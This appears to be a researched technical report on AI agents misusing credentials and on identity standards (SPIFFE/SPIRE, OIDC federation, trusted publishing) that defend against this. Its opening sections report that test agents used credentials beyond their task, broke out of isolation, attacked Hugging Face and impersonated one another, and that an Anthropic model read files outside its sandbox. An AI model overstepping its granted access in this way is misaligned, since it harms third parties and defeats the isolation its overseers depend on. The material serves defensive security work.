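Some agents treated the board as a source of permission. One that had obtained cloud credentials noted that no other agent had asked it to hold back and that nothing on the board forbade using them outside Hugging Face. Another agent asked on the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from somebody else's account, and dropped the idea when a second agent objected. Neither agent had authority from OpenAI to approve or forbid this.

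The agents also couldn't be sure who had written a message, because anyone could post on the board under any name. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but nobody had vouched for who that agent was. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

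The investigators had unusually good access, but it had limits. They worked at OpenAI for six days with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI set the period they could study, which ended on 13 July, so they did not examine the reuse of the signing key. They could not run the internal model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, although they state that, except where marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The transcripts were far too long to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

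### A new kind of threat, or ordinary failures

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system designing and carrying out such an attack. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

Horatau, a security engineer, sees a familiar operational failure in OpenAI's setup. OpenAI wanted to isolate the agents but let all of them write to Artifactory, a service with internet access. Many of them logged in as the same user, so Artifactory could not tell them apart. He thinks almost everything OpenAI presents as a capability of the model resulted from the model and the environment together.

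SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes a position between the two, describing the techniques as mundane and the autonomy as new. It says that once the agents could run code, the attack relied mostly on exposed service credentials. It recommends old remedies, such as narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and monitoring of software accounts. The article predates OpenAI's technical report and advises readers to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until someone corroborates it. Wijk and colleagues have since corroborated the part about the attack on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face described the intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was involved.

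Horatau is right about the credentials. The shared credential had the same weaknesses as the invented company's database key, and the leaked Hugging Face tokens should have stopped working long before any agent found them. But better credentials would not have been enough. After OpenAI removed the shared credential, agents were back on the internet within two days and later found several previously unknown flaws. An ordinary program given the same careless access would have installed its packages and stopped. Most of the weaknesses were familiar, but hundreds of agents searched for them persistently and shared what they found, so companies have much less time to correct familiar mistakes.

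OpenAI stresses that it had turned off its production safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and without the usual system prompts (standing instructions to the model). After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using the production system prompt and agent software could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on records of the incident. It found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

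These results are encouraging but preliminary. OpenAI gives no absolute rate, so it is unclear how often the behaviour remains after a hundredfold drop. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards. OpenAI also compared its own products with a research setting that uses short, generic instructions. A company that builds a billing agent with its own software and a brief prompt may be closer to that research setting, so it might not get the same reduction.

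### Similar behaviour in Anthropic's models

Anthropic has reported similar behaviour in its own models. Its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 flagged problem actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. The figure isn't specific to credentials. A completion is a single model response, and a long task can involve hundreds, so the share of tasks affected could be higher. Monitoring can also miss problem actions. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

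Early versions of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, searched quite aggressively for credentials. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's documentation, says that in some cases they read credentials for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says that in such incidents the model took reckless measures to complete users' difficult tasks, and that all the severe cases involved versions that predated some of Anthropic's most effective training changes.

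### Whether agents keep keys for themselves

An agent trying to keep itself running might keep a key after its task ended, or hide one so that nobody could cut off its access. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report a case of this. Anthropic says the actions it flagged in Mythos 5.1 served the user's task, not an independent goal.

Some events in the OpenAI incident look like preparation for the future, though they may only have served the agents' current tasks. Agents created lasting administrator accounts, and on 9 July they obtained Artifactory tokens that were valid for a year, far longer than any test would run. But lasting access helped agents that were still working on their tasks, and the one-year lifetime may simply have been what Artifactory offered. Agents also saved copies of their notes in case their containers restarted. The agent that started the July message board passed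 its findings to a newcomer with a larger computing budget, but the newcomer had the same task.

Other behaviour is evidence against the agents wanting to survive. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help other agents cheat. When credentials stopped working on 13 July, the agents that Wijk and colleagues quote reacted mildly. One considered creating a replacement token for its current task but decided to wait, another mistook the loss of access for an outage, and a third told the board that the token no longer worked.

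OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access, information and credentials that might be useful to other agents in the group. This was the closest they came to keeping credentials for their own sake, though they still seem to have wanted them for passing tests, either their own or one another's. This behavior could leave a fleet with a growing store of credentials that can't be explained by any single task.

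These records show no self-preservation, but that is only weak evidence that agents lack it. Wijk and colleagues describe searches for deception, tampering and attempts to alert humans, but none specifically for agents trying to stay in operation. Many of the most active agents also stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. The transcripts therefore show little of what agents do with a key after finishing a task, when a wish to keep it for other purposes would be easiest to see.

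## Issuing an identity to a running agent with SPIFFE

Nearly all the credentials in these incidents were text stored where a thief or an agent could read it. A company can move its credentials into a vault, a service that stores secrets and releases them on request, but the vault has to check who is asking. The billing agent therefore needs a password for the vault, and the company has to store that password somewhere. Storing it in a second vault would require another password. The title of the SPIFFE project's book, *Solving the bottom turtle*, refers to this problem through the story of a world that rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle.

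SPIFFE, the open standard for workload identity, lets a program obtain an identity without presenting a secret. Other software checks which machine the program runs on and how it was started, and issues the identity based on that evidence. Most organisations use SPIRE for this.

### From the machine to the process

SPIRE consists of a central server and a smaller program on every machine. Its documentation calls the smaller program the SPIRE Agent, but it involves no AI, so "node helper" is a less confusing name. The server holds the signing keys and a list of registration entries. Each entry pairs a SPIFFE ID, the name a program will receive, with selectors, the properties that the program must have. An administrator at the invented company might register the billing agent like this:

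- **SPIFFE ID:** `spiffe://example.com/support/billing-agent`
- **Parent:** the node helpers on the company's Kubernetes cluster
- **Selectors:** the namespace (a named section of the cluster) `support`, the service account `billing-agent`, and one particular container image

A program must match all the selectors to receive the ID.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what a node helper does when its machine starts. The helper first has to prove which machine it is on, a step called node attestation. On Amazon's cloud, it sends the server an identity document that Amazon provides to that virtual machine, and the server checks the document with Amazon. On a Kubernetes cluster, the helper can present a token from Kubernetes, and on the company's own hardware it can use a key in a security chip. If the proof is good, the server sends the helper its own identity and the registration entries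 for programs that may run on that machine. The helper then creates a private key for each entry, has the server sign a matching certificate, and keeps both ready.

The billing agent then starts and requests its identity through a socket, a connection point inside the machine, without giving a name or password. The operating system's kernel identifies the process that opened the connection, and the helper looks up that process's details through the kernel and the local Kubernetes software. If the namespace, service account and image match the entry, the helper returns the agent's SVID, a short-lived certificate that carries its SPIFFE identity, along with the certificate's key.

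The chain of passwords therefore ends at the cloud provider and the operating system, which the company already had to trust. The helper still needs a way to recognise the real server, so an administrator usually gives it the server's public certificate in advance. The certificate isn't secret, but anyone who could replace it could pose as the server. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists an option to skip verifying the server, meant only for testing. Where no platform can confirm a machine's identity, the administrator can give its helper a single-use token. This is again a stored secret, but by default it expires after ten minutes.

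### Certificates, tokens and their lifetimes

SPIRE normally issues two kinds of SVID. The default lifetimes below come from SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*.

| | X.509-SVID | JWT-SVID |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Certificate with a private key | Signed token |
| Use | Proves the agent's identity when it opens an encrypted connection | Travels with a request |
| If somebody copies it | Useless without the private key | Works until it expires |
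| Issued | In advance | When the agent asks, for a named recipient |
| Default lifetime | 1 hour | 5 minutes |

The certificate is safer, but it works only between the two ends of one encrypted connection. Many companies put a gateway in front of a database. The gateway ends the agent's connection and opens a new one, so the database receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. A JWT-SVID can pass through the gateway inside the request, but it is a bearer token, so the gateway could reuse it during those five minutes.

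A newer format, the WIT-SVID, is meant to solve this. It is a token tied to a private key, which the agent uses to sign a short proof for each request. The token can pass through a gateway, and someone who copies it can't sign new requests without the key. SPIRE's support for WIT-SVIDs is experimental and off by default.

### The cost of renewing 2,000 identities

By default, the node helper renews a certificate halfway through its life, so it replaces a one-hour certificate after 30 minutes. If each of the company's 2,000 agents had its own certificate, the server would sign 2,000 certificates every 30 minutes, or about 1.1 a second. If the agents instead replaced five-minute tokens every 2.5 minutes, the server would sign about 13 tokens a second. Neither rate should be a problem, because SPIRE's default limit is 500 signing requests a second from a single network address.

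Starting agents can create more work than renewing their certificates. Suppose the average instance lives for five minutes and has its own registration entry. To keep 2,000 instances running, the orchestrator must create almost seven entries a second and delete as many, and few agents will live long enough to renew a certificate.

The helpers also check the server for changes every five seconds. A cluster of 100 machines therefore makes 20 checks a second, and SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE* identifies the database behind these checks as the biggest bottleneck. Its rough guidelines, based on a test environment, suggest two 16-core servers for 1,000 workloads on 100 machines and four for 10,000 workloads. The invented company falls between the two, so it can manage this, but the servers need proper maintenance.

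The five-second interval also affects how quickly a new agent can begin work. The server refreshes its copy of the entries every five seconds too, so a new entry might take about ten seconds to reach the right machine. That delay hardly matters for a service that runs for months, but it is a noticeable part of a two-minute agent's running time.

Renewing early gives the company some protection if the server fails. A working agent always has at least 30 minutes left on its certificate, while an agent that depends on JWT-SVIDs may be without a valid token within five minutes. An administrator can configure SPIRE to tolerate a longer outage, but the shortest setting is 24 hours and requires certificates that last at least 36 hours. A thief who copied a certificate and its key could then use them for up to a day and a half. With the default settings, a stolen certificate expires within an hour,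 even if nobody notices the theft.

Recovery after an outage can be slow too. The server accepts one node attestation a second from each network address. If all 100 machines restart behind a load balancer that hides their addresses, the last one may wait more than a minute and a half. SPIRE can read the original addresses from the load balancer, but somebody has to configure this before the outage.

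### Accepting another organisation's agents

The `example.com` in the billing agent's ID is its trust domain, which covers all the identities that one authority signs. A program can check any SVID from the domain if it has the domain's trust bundle, a small file of public keys. A company may run several domains, for example to keep test systems apart from live ones.

Suppose the invented company uses an outside payment processor that also runs SPIFFE. Each organisation publishes its trust bundle at a web address and sets up its server to fetch the other's bundle regularly, so new keys arrive automatically. To confirm that it is fetching the real bundle, the server checks either the site's ordinary web certificate or a SPIFFE ID that the partner supplied beforehand. The company's administrator also marks which registration entries need the processor's keys. The billing agent and the processor's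 refund service can then verify each other without a shared secret.

This arrangement, called federation, only establishes who is calling. The processor still decides whether the billing agent may request a refund. Someone who stole the processor's signing key could pose as any of the processor's programs, but not as the company's, because each bundle can only verify identities from its own domain. A cloud provider that doesn't run SPIFFE can often accept JWT-SVIDs through OIDC federation.

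### What an SVID doesn't establish

An SVID shows that a process matched a registration entry, and identical copies of an agent match the same entry. If the company runs 300 billing agents, all 300 can have the ID `spiffe://example.com/support/billing-agent`. Copies on the same machine can receive the same certificate and private key, because the helper keeps one certificate and key ready for each entry. If a log records only the SPIFFE ID, nobody can tell from it which copy read the March payments. OpenAI's test agents would probably have had the same problem, because thousands of copies started from one image would have shared an ID unless OpenAI had registered each one.

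The company could give each instance its own entry, which would require the extra database work described above. It could also keep the shared ID for permissions and have the orchestrator record which instance ran where and when. This takes less work, but investigators would have to match two sets of records, and two copies on one machine might still be indistinguishable in the database.

Attestation also doesn't check most of what determines an agent's behavior, which is why Otsuka and colleagues consider workload identity insufficient on its own. The image selector can confirm that the billing agent is running the approved program. But the agent's instructions may arrive after it starts, its model may run on another company's servers, and a customer's complaint may contain a prompt injection. None of this changes the selectors, so an agent that has begun to misuse customer data will still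 get a new certificate every 30 minutes.

Restricting an SVID to the agent program is harder when the agent can run commands. A coding agent normally executes code inside its own container, and a process it starts there may have the same namespace, service account and image as the agent program. The helper would then give that process the same SVID and private key. This would break Kasselman and colleagues' rule that the model must never have access to credentials, even though nobody had stored a secret in a file. Running the commands in a separate container would help, provided that only the agent program's container could reach the helper's socket.

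Another way to keep the key from the agent is to let a proxy hold it. SPIRE supports this with Envoy, a widely used proxy, which collects the SVID and makes the encrypted connections. The identity then belongs to the proxy, and anything that can send traffic through the proxy can act as the billing agent. SPIRE can also let an approved program collect SVIDs for other programs, and SPIFFE states that this lets the approved program impersonate them "by-design". In one version, the approved program lists the other program's selectors and SPIRE accepts them without checking. In a newer, experimental version, SPIRE itself checks the other program, which at least prevents the approved program from inventing the evidence.

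A compromised machine is more serious, since every check on a process depends on an uncompromised kernel and node helper. An attacker with full control of the machine can take the keys that the helper holds. The server sends each helper only the entries for programs that may run on its machine, which should limit the damage to those programs. But Kubernetes can place an agent on almost any machine, so an administrator may well cover the whole cluster with a shared name for a group of machines, which SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* calls a node alias. Every helper could then obtain the billing agent's identity, including helpers on machines that have only run coding agents. Putting billing agents on their own group of machines would restore the limit, but some of those machines would sit idle.

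The server is the most valuable target because anyone who takes its signing key can create an SVID for any program in the trust domain. SPIRE's signing keys last 24 hours by default. The same limit would have made Artifactory's stolen key useless by the time OpenAI's agents reused it six days later. A short lifetime doesn't help against an attacker who still controls the server and can take each new key.

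An attacker with administrator rights on the server can impersonate the billing agent without the key, by adding a registration entry that gives the agent's ID to another program. The server will then sign that program's certificate as usual. SPIRE can record administrators' actions in an audit log, but the log is off by default. Large organisations can limit the damage by nesting servers, so that a top server holds the main key and issues temporary signing certificates to servers for individual regions or clusters. The lower servers keep working if the top one fails, and operators can keep the top server away from ordinary traffic.

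### The IETF draft and its status

SPIFFE covers identity and leaves permissions to other systems. A draft by Kasselman and colleagues (draft-klrc-aiagent-auth) describes how to combine SPIFFE with other standards into what they call an Agent Identity Management System. They drew heavily on WIMSE, an IETF working group on identity for running software. According to API Evangelist, WIMSE aims to extend SPIFFE's model beyond one implementation and to define the messages that SPIFFE leaves to each deployment.

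In the billing case, the agent would first get an SVID. It would use the SVID instead of a stored password to prove its identity to the company's authorisation server, and receive an OAuth token that names both the agent and the support employee. It would then present the token to the database. If the security team later marked the agent as suspicious, a warning could reach the database through the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID standard for sending security alerts between services. The draft requires a service that receives such a warning to stop using cached tokens and decisions that are no longer valid. It also calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity.

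The draft is less specific about what an issuer has to check. In the March 2026 version by Kasselman and colleagues, attestation was a separate layer. The July version makes it part of issuing credentials, calls it "posture assessment", and requires no particular method. One organisation could require evidence from a security chip while another relied on its operator's word, and both could follow the draft. A partner that accepts their agents would need to ask what each issuer checks.

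The WIMSE group adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, and on 9 September 2026 a new document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, replaced it. The original draft's official page lists it as expired, but work on the text continues in the new document. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change a great deal. The draft also relies on other unfinished documents. API Evangelist counts eight revisions of WIMSE's architecture draft since April 2024 and no WIMSE document published as an IETF standard. At the July meeting, the people working on several of the drafts hoped to finish them by the next meeting, in San Francisco.

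### Existing standards or new ones

Jeff Lombardo of Amazon's cloud division, who co-wrote the draft, argues for building on existing identity tools. In *Assembly Required*, he recalls IETF groups each approaching agents from the point of view of their own technology, although the identity field had spent almost two decades building tools for the same jobs. Kasselman and colleagues warn that separate inventions will be incompatible and repeat work. Several of them work for companies that sell identity or security products, so they have a commercial interest in this view. But reusing existing tools does have a considerable practical advantage, because the invented company's database and cloud provider can already check certificates or OAuth tokens. A new kind of identity would be useless until they added support for it.

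According to IETF (2026) minutes of a June discussion, Yaron Sheffer supported the draft but compared it to a "shopping list of standards" and asked how WIMSE and OAuth would fit together. The July version's security section mostly refers readers to the security sections of the standards it combines. This is a weakness because two standards that are secure on their own can be unsafe together, for example if each leaves the same check to the other.

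Others questioned the premise that an agent is a workload. According to notes from the July IETF meeting, one participant opposed adopting the draft for now, saying it conflated definitions, and another asked whether an agent with only a client name and a password counts as a workload. The second question matters for rented agents. If a supplier hosts the billing agent, the company can't install a node helper on the supplier's machines or inspect the process.

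Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, tries to cover such agents without a new identity system. Carleton, who works at Anthropic, proposes that the platform hosting the agents sign a token for each one, using a separate issuer for each customer. A service would decide once whether to trust that issuer. Each agent would get an identifier that the platform never reuses, so a new agent couldn't inherit permissions that somebody forgot to remove from an old one. The service would have to trust the platform to identify each agent correctly, as it trusts SPIRE inside a company.

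The argument for new standards is strongest where agents from different organisations interact. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing mechanisms assume one trust domain and a short delegation chain, and that they can't adequately limit or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly. King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, also address agents that communicate across trust domains. A digital credentials group at W3C, the web standards body, heard a proposal for a new standard, Model Context Protocol Identity, that would cover identity, delegation and accountability together, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026).

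Agents whose organisations have no existing connection could identify themselves with decentralised identifiers, or DIDs. The owner of a DID creates it and controls the matching keys, and others can look up the public key without asking a central issuer. If the billing agent contacted a new small supplier's agent, SPIFFE federation would require administrators on both sides to set up the connection first. With DIDs, each agent could immediately prove control of its identifier and show signed statements from third parties, such as a business register's confirmation of which company owns the agent.

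But a DID has the same limitation as the signed messages on OpenAI's message board. Control of a key doesn't show who is behind it until someone the recipient trusts identifies the owner. The supplier would still need a list of trusted registers, much as a SPIFFE server needs a list of trusted domains. However, one register could vouch for thousands of companies, so each pair of companies wouldn't need its own arrangement.

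The invented company has little reason to wait for any of this for its 2,000 internal agents. It controls the machines and can run SPIRE now, and it can federate with a payment processor it already has a contract with. A new system would be most useful for agents that deal with strangers, and existing standards may cover part of that too. At the July meeting, two WIMSE participants proposed a standard way for one trust domain to find another's keys, modelled on a method OAuth uses. This would remove some of the manual setup, but the company would still have to decide which strangers to trust.

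## Exchanging an identity for cloud and outside access with OIDC

An SVID identifies the billing agent to software that can check SPIFFE identities. But the invented company's cloud storage and language model belong to other companies, which have their own accounts and credentials. OIDC federation is the usual way to reach them without a stored key. OpenID Connect (OIDC) is a standard for signed identity tokens, best known for letting people log in to one website with an account from another. With federation, a program presents a token from an issuer that the company has told its cloud provider to trust, and the provider returns temporary credentials.

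### One exchange, from a build job to AWS

Suppose the invented company keeps the billing agent's code on GitHub. When a developer merges a change, GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, builds a new container image and uploads it to the company's AWS account. Without federation, the job would need an AWS key saved in the repository's settings. With it, the job asks GitHub for a JWT that includes these claims:

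| Claim | Value | What it tells AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | GitHub Actions' token service | Who signed the token |
| Audience | AWS's token service | Which service the token is for |
| Subject | `repo:example-co/billing-agent:ref:refs/heads/main` | Which repository and branch the job ran from |
| Expiry | A few minutes away | When to stop accepting the token |

The job sends the token to AWS and names the role it wants. A role is a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily, and each role has a trust rule that determines who may take it. In plain words, the rule here is:

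> A program may take the role `upload-billing-agent` if GitHub Actions signed its token, the audience is AWS's token service, and the subject is exactly `repo:example-co/billing-agent:ref:refs/heads/main`.

AWS checks the signature using GitHub's public keys, which it fetches from a standard address. It then checks the expiry time and compares the issuer, audience and subject with the rule. If everything matches, it returns temporary credentials, and the job uploads the image. The audience check stops a service that receives one of the company's tokens from using it with AWS. According to GitHub's AWS setup guide, the job also needs permission to request an identity token, but that permission doesn't give it access to anything else.

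An agent in a Kubernetes pod (one or more containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit) can do the same with a different issuer. Kubernetes writes a token to a file in the pod and replaces it before it expires. The token's subject would be `system:serviceaccount:support:billing-agent`, which all 300 billing agents would share, as they share a SPIFFE ID. GitHub's tokens are more specific. In November 2025, GitHub added a claim that identifies the exact job, which helps investigators trace a request (GitHub, 2025).

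### How a trust rule admits strangers

GitHub signs all its customers' tokens as the same issuer. A valid signature therefore shows only that some job on GitHub requested the token, and the subject condition separates the invented company's jobs from everyone else's. If an administrator leaves out that condition, any GitHub user can run a job that takes the role. A Kubernetes cluster usually has its own issuer, so the same mistake there would admit only other pods in that cluster.

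The mistake was common enough for several groups of researchers to find it independently in 2023. For *No keys attached* (2023), researchers at Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells monitoring and security software, searched public job files and collected more than 500 role names from over 275 AWS accounts. They then tried to assume each role from an unrelated repository and succeeded with "a number of" them, which a later talk description from the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2024) puts at dozens. The sample included only roles whose names had been published, so the result doesn't give a rate for all AWS accounts. Engineers at the dating company Tinder ran similar tests and had expected to find one or two vulnerable roles. In Tinder's *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations*, the most common error was a missing subject check.

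One of Datadog's cases shows how a careful administrator can make this mistake. The UK's Government Digital Service had written both a subject and an audience condition for a role that copied its private code to AWS, but put them under two identical headings in a file for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from text files. Terraform kept only the last heading, so the subject condition was lost. The file probably looked safe to a reader, but the role let Datadog read private repositories and would have let an attacker change them. The government team fixed the rule within 26 hours of the report and found no sign of misuse in its logs. The copies were only a backup, so malicious changes would not have reached the live website immediately. Trying to use the role from an unrelated repository would have exposed the error, because the attempt should have failed.

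AWS now prevents the simplest form of this misconfiguration. Since June 2025, it has refused to create a role that trusts GitHub or certain other shared issuers if the role has no condition on the required claim. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* adds that changes to an existing role fail for the same reason. But Datadog points out that vulnerable roles created earlier still work, so a role that nobody edits can remain open for years.

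A condition can also be too broad. GitHub's guide includes an example that ends in a wildcard, `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:*`, which accepts any branch of the repository. If the invented company used this pattern, a coding agent with permission to push a branch could add a job to that branch and take the upload role without finding or stealing a key. An exact match on the main branch would prevent this, as long as the agent can't merge its own changes.

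Administrators had a reason to use wildcards. The subject in a GitHub token contains either the branch or the environment, a named deployment target that can require a person's approval. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, explains that an AWS rule that checked only the subject couldn't require both. In January 2026, AWS began to support checks on more of GitHub's claims. Jones warns in *AWS STS Finally Lets You Write Trust Policies That Actually Mean Something* that many existing roles probably still have broad subject conditions.

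### When someone else registers an old name

Even an exact rule can become unsafe if someone else takes over the name it relies on. GitHub lets people register an abandoned account name after a waiting period. If the invented company renamed its GitHub organisation but didn't update the AWS rule, the next owner of the old name could run jobs with the subject that the rule accepts.

Skverer (2026), in *Sub:jugation*, looked for such rules in cloud environments monitored by Astrix, a company that sells tools for managing software identities. Of the GitHub account names that AWS roles trusted, 14% were unregistered and available. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, the share was 24%. These figures don't show what share of roles or companies were affected, and Astrix's customers may not be typical. But they come from real trust rules, which outside researchers rarely see.

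Skverer's estimate of what an outsider could exploit is less certain. In public job files, about 13% of the jobs that used federation to reach a cloud showed the cloud identity openly. He multiplied this by roughly 60 abandoned names a month to get eight exposed identities a month. The estimate assumes that abandoned accounts reveal cloud identities as often as active ones do, and that the cloud roles still exist.

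GitHub's fix adds permanent numbers to the subject, as in `repo:example-co@123456/billing-agent@456789`. A new owner of the name gets a different number, so the old rule no longer matches. According to GitHub (2026), repositories created or renamed after 15 July 2026 use this format automatically, but older ones keep the old format until somebody opts in. GitHub's first version joined the name and number with a hyphen. Account names can also contain hyphens, so somebody could have registered a name that produced another organisation's new subject, as BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* describes. GitHub withdrew that version after about a day, and BoostSecurity knows of no victims.

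Changing the format also breaks any rule that expects the old one. For Microsoft's cloud, Entra Diff's *Migrate GitHub Actions federated identity credentials to immutable subjects* gives a safe order: add a rule for the new subject, test it, then remove the old rule.

### What a thief can still take

Federation removes the stored key, so a repository or an old container image has no long-lived key to leak. The cloud still returns a bearer credential, which a thief can normally use until it expires or somebody cancels the session. On AWS these sessions last one hour by default. A program can ask for as little as 15 minutes, and an administrator can raise a role's limit to 12 hours.

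An hour is a great improvement on a key that works for years, but the attackers described earlier gained administrator rights in eight minutes. The upload job probably needs only a few minutes, so a 15-minute session would be better. A 12-hour session would bring back much of the risk that federation was meant to remove.

Someone could also steal the identity token before the exchange. GitHub's tokens last less than five minutes, according to Datadog, and some services also check that a token hasn't been used before. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, does this, but its second security audit found that it deleted its record of a used token slightly before it stopped accepting that token, so the token could briefly be reused (PyPI, 2026).

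The company also has to trust the issuer completely. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, a guide for customers, warns that federation is only as strong as the identity provider that signs the token. Anyone who obtained GitHub's signing key could pose as any repository to every cloud that accepts GitHub's tokens. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* says that OpenAI keeps copies of issuers' public keys for ten minutes, so it might accept forged tokens for that long after an issuer withdraws a stolen key.

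### What federation changed for package registries

Package registries are a good test of federation because attackers often steal publishing tokens. The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm using stolen tokens. With trusted publishing, a project's maintainers tell the registry which repository and job may publish its packages. The job then exchanges its identity token for a short-lived upload token, so the project doesn't have to store a publishing token.

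Many projects have switched to trusted publishing, but probably not most. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used it and that it accounted for over 20% of the year's uploads. In May 2026, Nesbitt (2026) scanned about 56,000 GitHub repositories that use PyPI's standard publishing tool. About 12,000 (22%) had migrated, and about 44,000 still stored a token. The two sources' figures aren't directly comparable, because one repository can publish several projects and some projects publish with other tools.

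Nesbitt also examined recent attacks, and they show which thefts federation can prevent:

- **lightning, April 2026.** The attacker had an old publishing token that had leaked by some other route. Trusted publishing alone would have stopped this.
- **Ultralytics, December 2024.** Attackers got malicious code into the project's build, which then published two infected versions. They had also copied the stored token and used it to upload two more. Trusted publishing would probably have stopped only the later pair.
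- **TanStack, May 2026.** Attackers ran code inside the project's publishing job and took the identity token from memory. Rapid7, a security vendor, counts 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages in about six minutes. npm accepted them because the token was genuine.

Nesbitt recommends tying publication to an environment that requires a person's approval. This stops an attacker who can start the publishing job, but it does not stop one whose code is already running inside it. The job should therefore do as little as possible, ideally only downloading a finished package and uploading it. The same advice applies to the invented company's upload job, especially if coding agents write the code it builds.

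GitHub, which owns npm, is also phasing out the old tokens. In December 2025 it revoked the long-lived "classic" tokens and limited new publishing tokens to 90 days (GitHub, *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). Some of the newer tokens could still bypass two-factor authentication, and a thief could use one to create more tokens. In July 2026 GitHub stopped these tokens from creating others (GitHub, *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). From about January 2027 they will also be unable to publish directly, and a person will have to approve each release (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026).

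Trusted publishing can also leave a public record of which job produced a release. A release uploaded with a stolen token lacks the usual record, so users could in principle spot the theft. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a setting in the package manager pnpm that refuses releases with weaker records than earlier ones. Only 17.5% of the attacked npm packages had an earlier record to compare with, so the setting could not help the rest. The attackers could have added the missing evidence to 15 of the 17 malicious releases that the setting flagged. The setting also blocked a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

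Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed. This is a simple precaution for coding agents, which may install packages many times a day without anyone watching. Trusted publishing seems to help mainly by removing the stored token, and only modestly through the public record.

### Model providers, and the keys that remain

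Anthropic and OpenAI, the two model providers whose stolen keys featured most in the earlier incidents, now accept federated tokens. Anthropic made this generally available on 17 June 2026 (*Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026). OpenAI offers it for its API and, in beta, for its coding agent Codex. Both accept tokens from GitHub, Kubernetes and the major clouds, and JWT-SVIDs from SPIRE, so the billing agent could use the identity it already has.

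At Anthropic, a federated session lasts an hour by default, and an administrator can set this to anything from one minute to 24 hours. The session also can't last longer than twice the time left on the identity token, though the minimum is always one minute. A new five-minute JWT-SVID would therefore give the billing agent at most ten minutes, even under a rule that allows an hour. By default, a session has the same permissions as an ordinary API key, so federation shortens a credential's life without limiting what it can be used for.

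Static keys are still necessary in some places, often because a specific combination of services isn't supported. OpenAI's federated tokens can't carry permissions for its Admin API, so a program that manages a company's OpenAI account through that API needs another credential. Nesbitt wrote in May 2026 that PyPI's trusted publishing didn't support build jobs shared between repositories. npm initially accepted trusted publishing only from GitHub and GitLab. CircleCI, a competing build service, hoped for approval in early 2026 and told its customers to replace their npm tokens every 90 days until npm added support.

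Tool servers are a less visible gap. An agent can log in to an MCP server with a short-lived token, but the server then needs its own login to Salesforce or GitHub. South notes that MCP doesn't fully standardise this second login and that it often relies on custom code. The server may well keep a long-lived key for it. The invented company should also expect some smaller suppliers, such as search or monitoring services, to offer only API keys.

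Anthropic's *Authentication* still lists API keys as suitable for local development, prototypes and scripts, but Anthropic also offers an interactive login that avoids them. The login is the better option on developers' own machines because many copies of keys start there.

### A migration order for 2,000 agents

The invented company can't replace everything at once. A sensible order would start with credentials that are powerful and easy to replace:

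1. **Existing trust rules.** Look for missing subject conditions, wildcards and GitHub names that the company no longer owns. This requires no changes to the agents, and a bad rule may already be open to strangers.
2. **Build jobs.** Replace the AWS keys in GitHub with federation. There are only a few of these jobs, but they can change what every agent runs, and most of the machines in the Shai-Hulud data were build servers.
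3. **Model keys.** Every agent needs access to a model, and thieves can sell a stolen key. Both providers let old keys work alongside federation, so the company can move one kind of agent at a time.
4. **Cloud storage.** Give each kind of agent its own role, which it takes with its Kubernetes token or SVID.
5. **The customer database.** This key would do the most damage if it leaked, but replacing it takes longest because the database needs a module to check tokens and the agent software has to change. Meanwhile, the company can remove the key from the coding agents, which never need customer data.
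6. **Services that accept only static keys.** Move these keys out of files and into a vault or credential broker, and replace them on a schedule.

The number of trust rules should stay manageable because agents of the same kind can share a rule. With ten kinds of agents and four outside services, the company would need at most 40 rules, compared with 8,000 if each instance had its own rules. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) warns that separate rules for every job or repository become hard to audit.

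Each move follows the same steps as the careful key replacement described earlier, but Anthropic's guide adds a check of which credential the program is using, because Anthropic's software prefers an API key to federation if it finds both. One forgotten setting in a container image could leave hundreds of agents on the old key. They would keep working, so the administrator might not notice until somebody revoked the key and the agents lost access.

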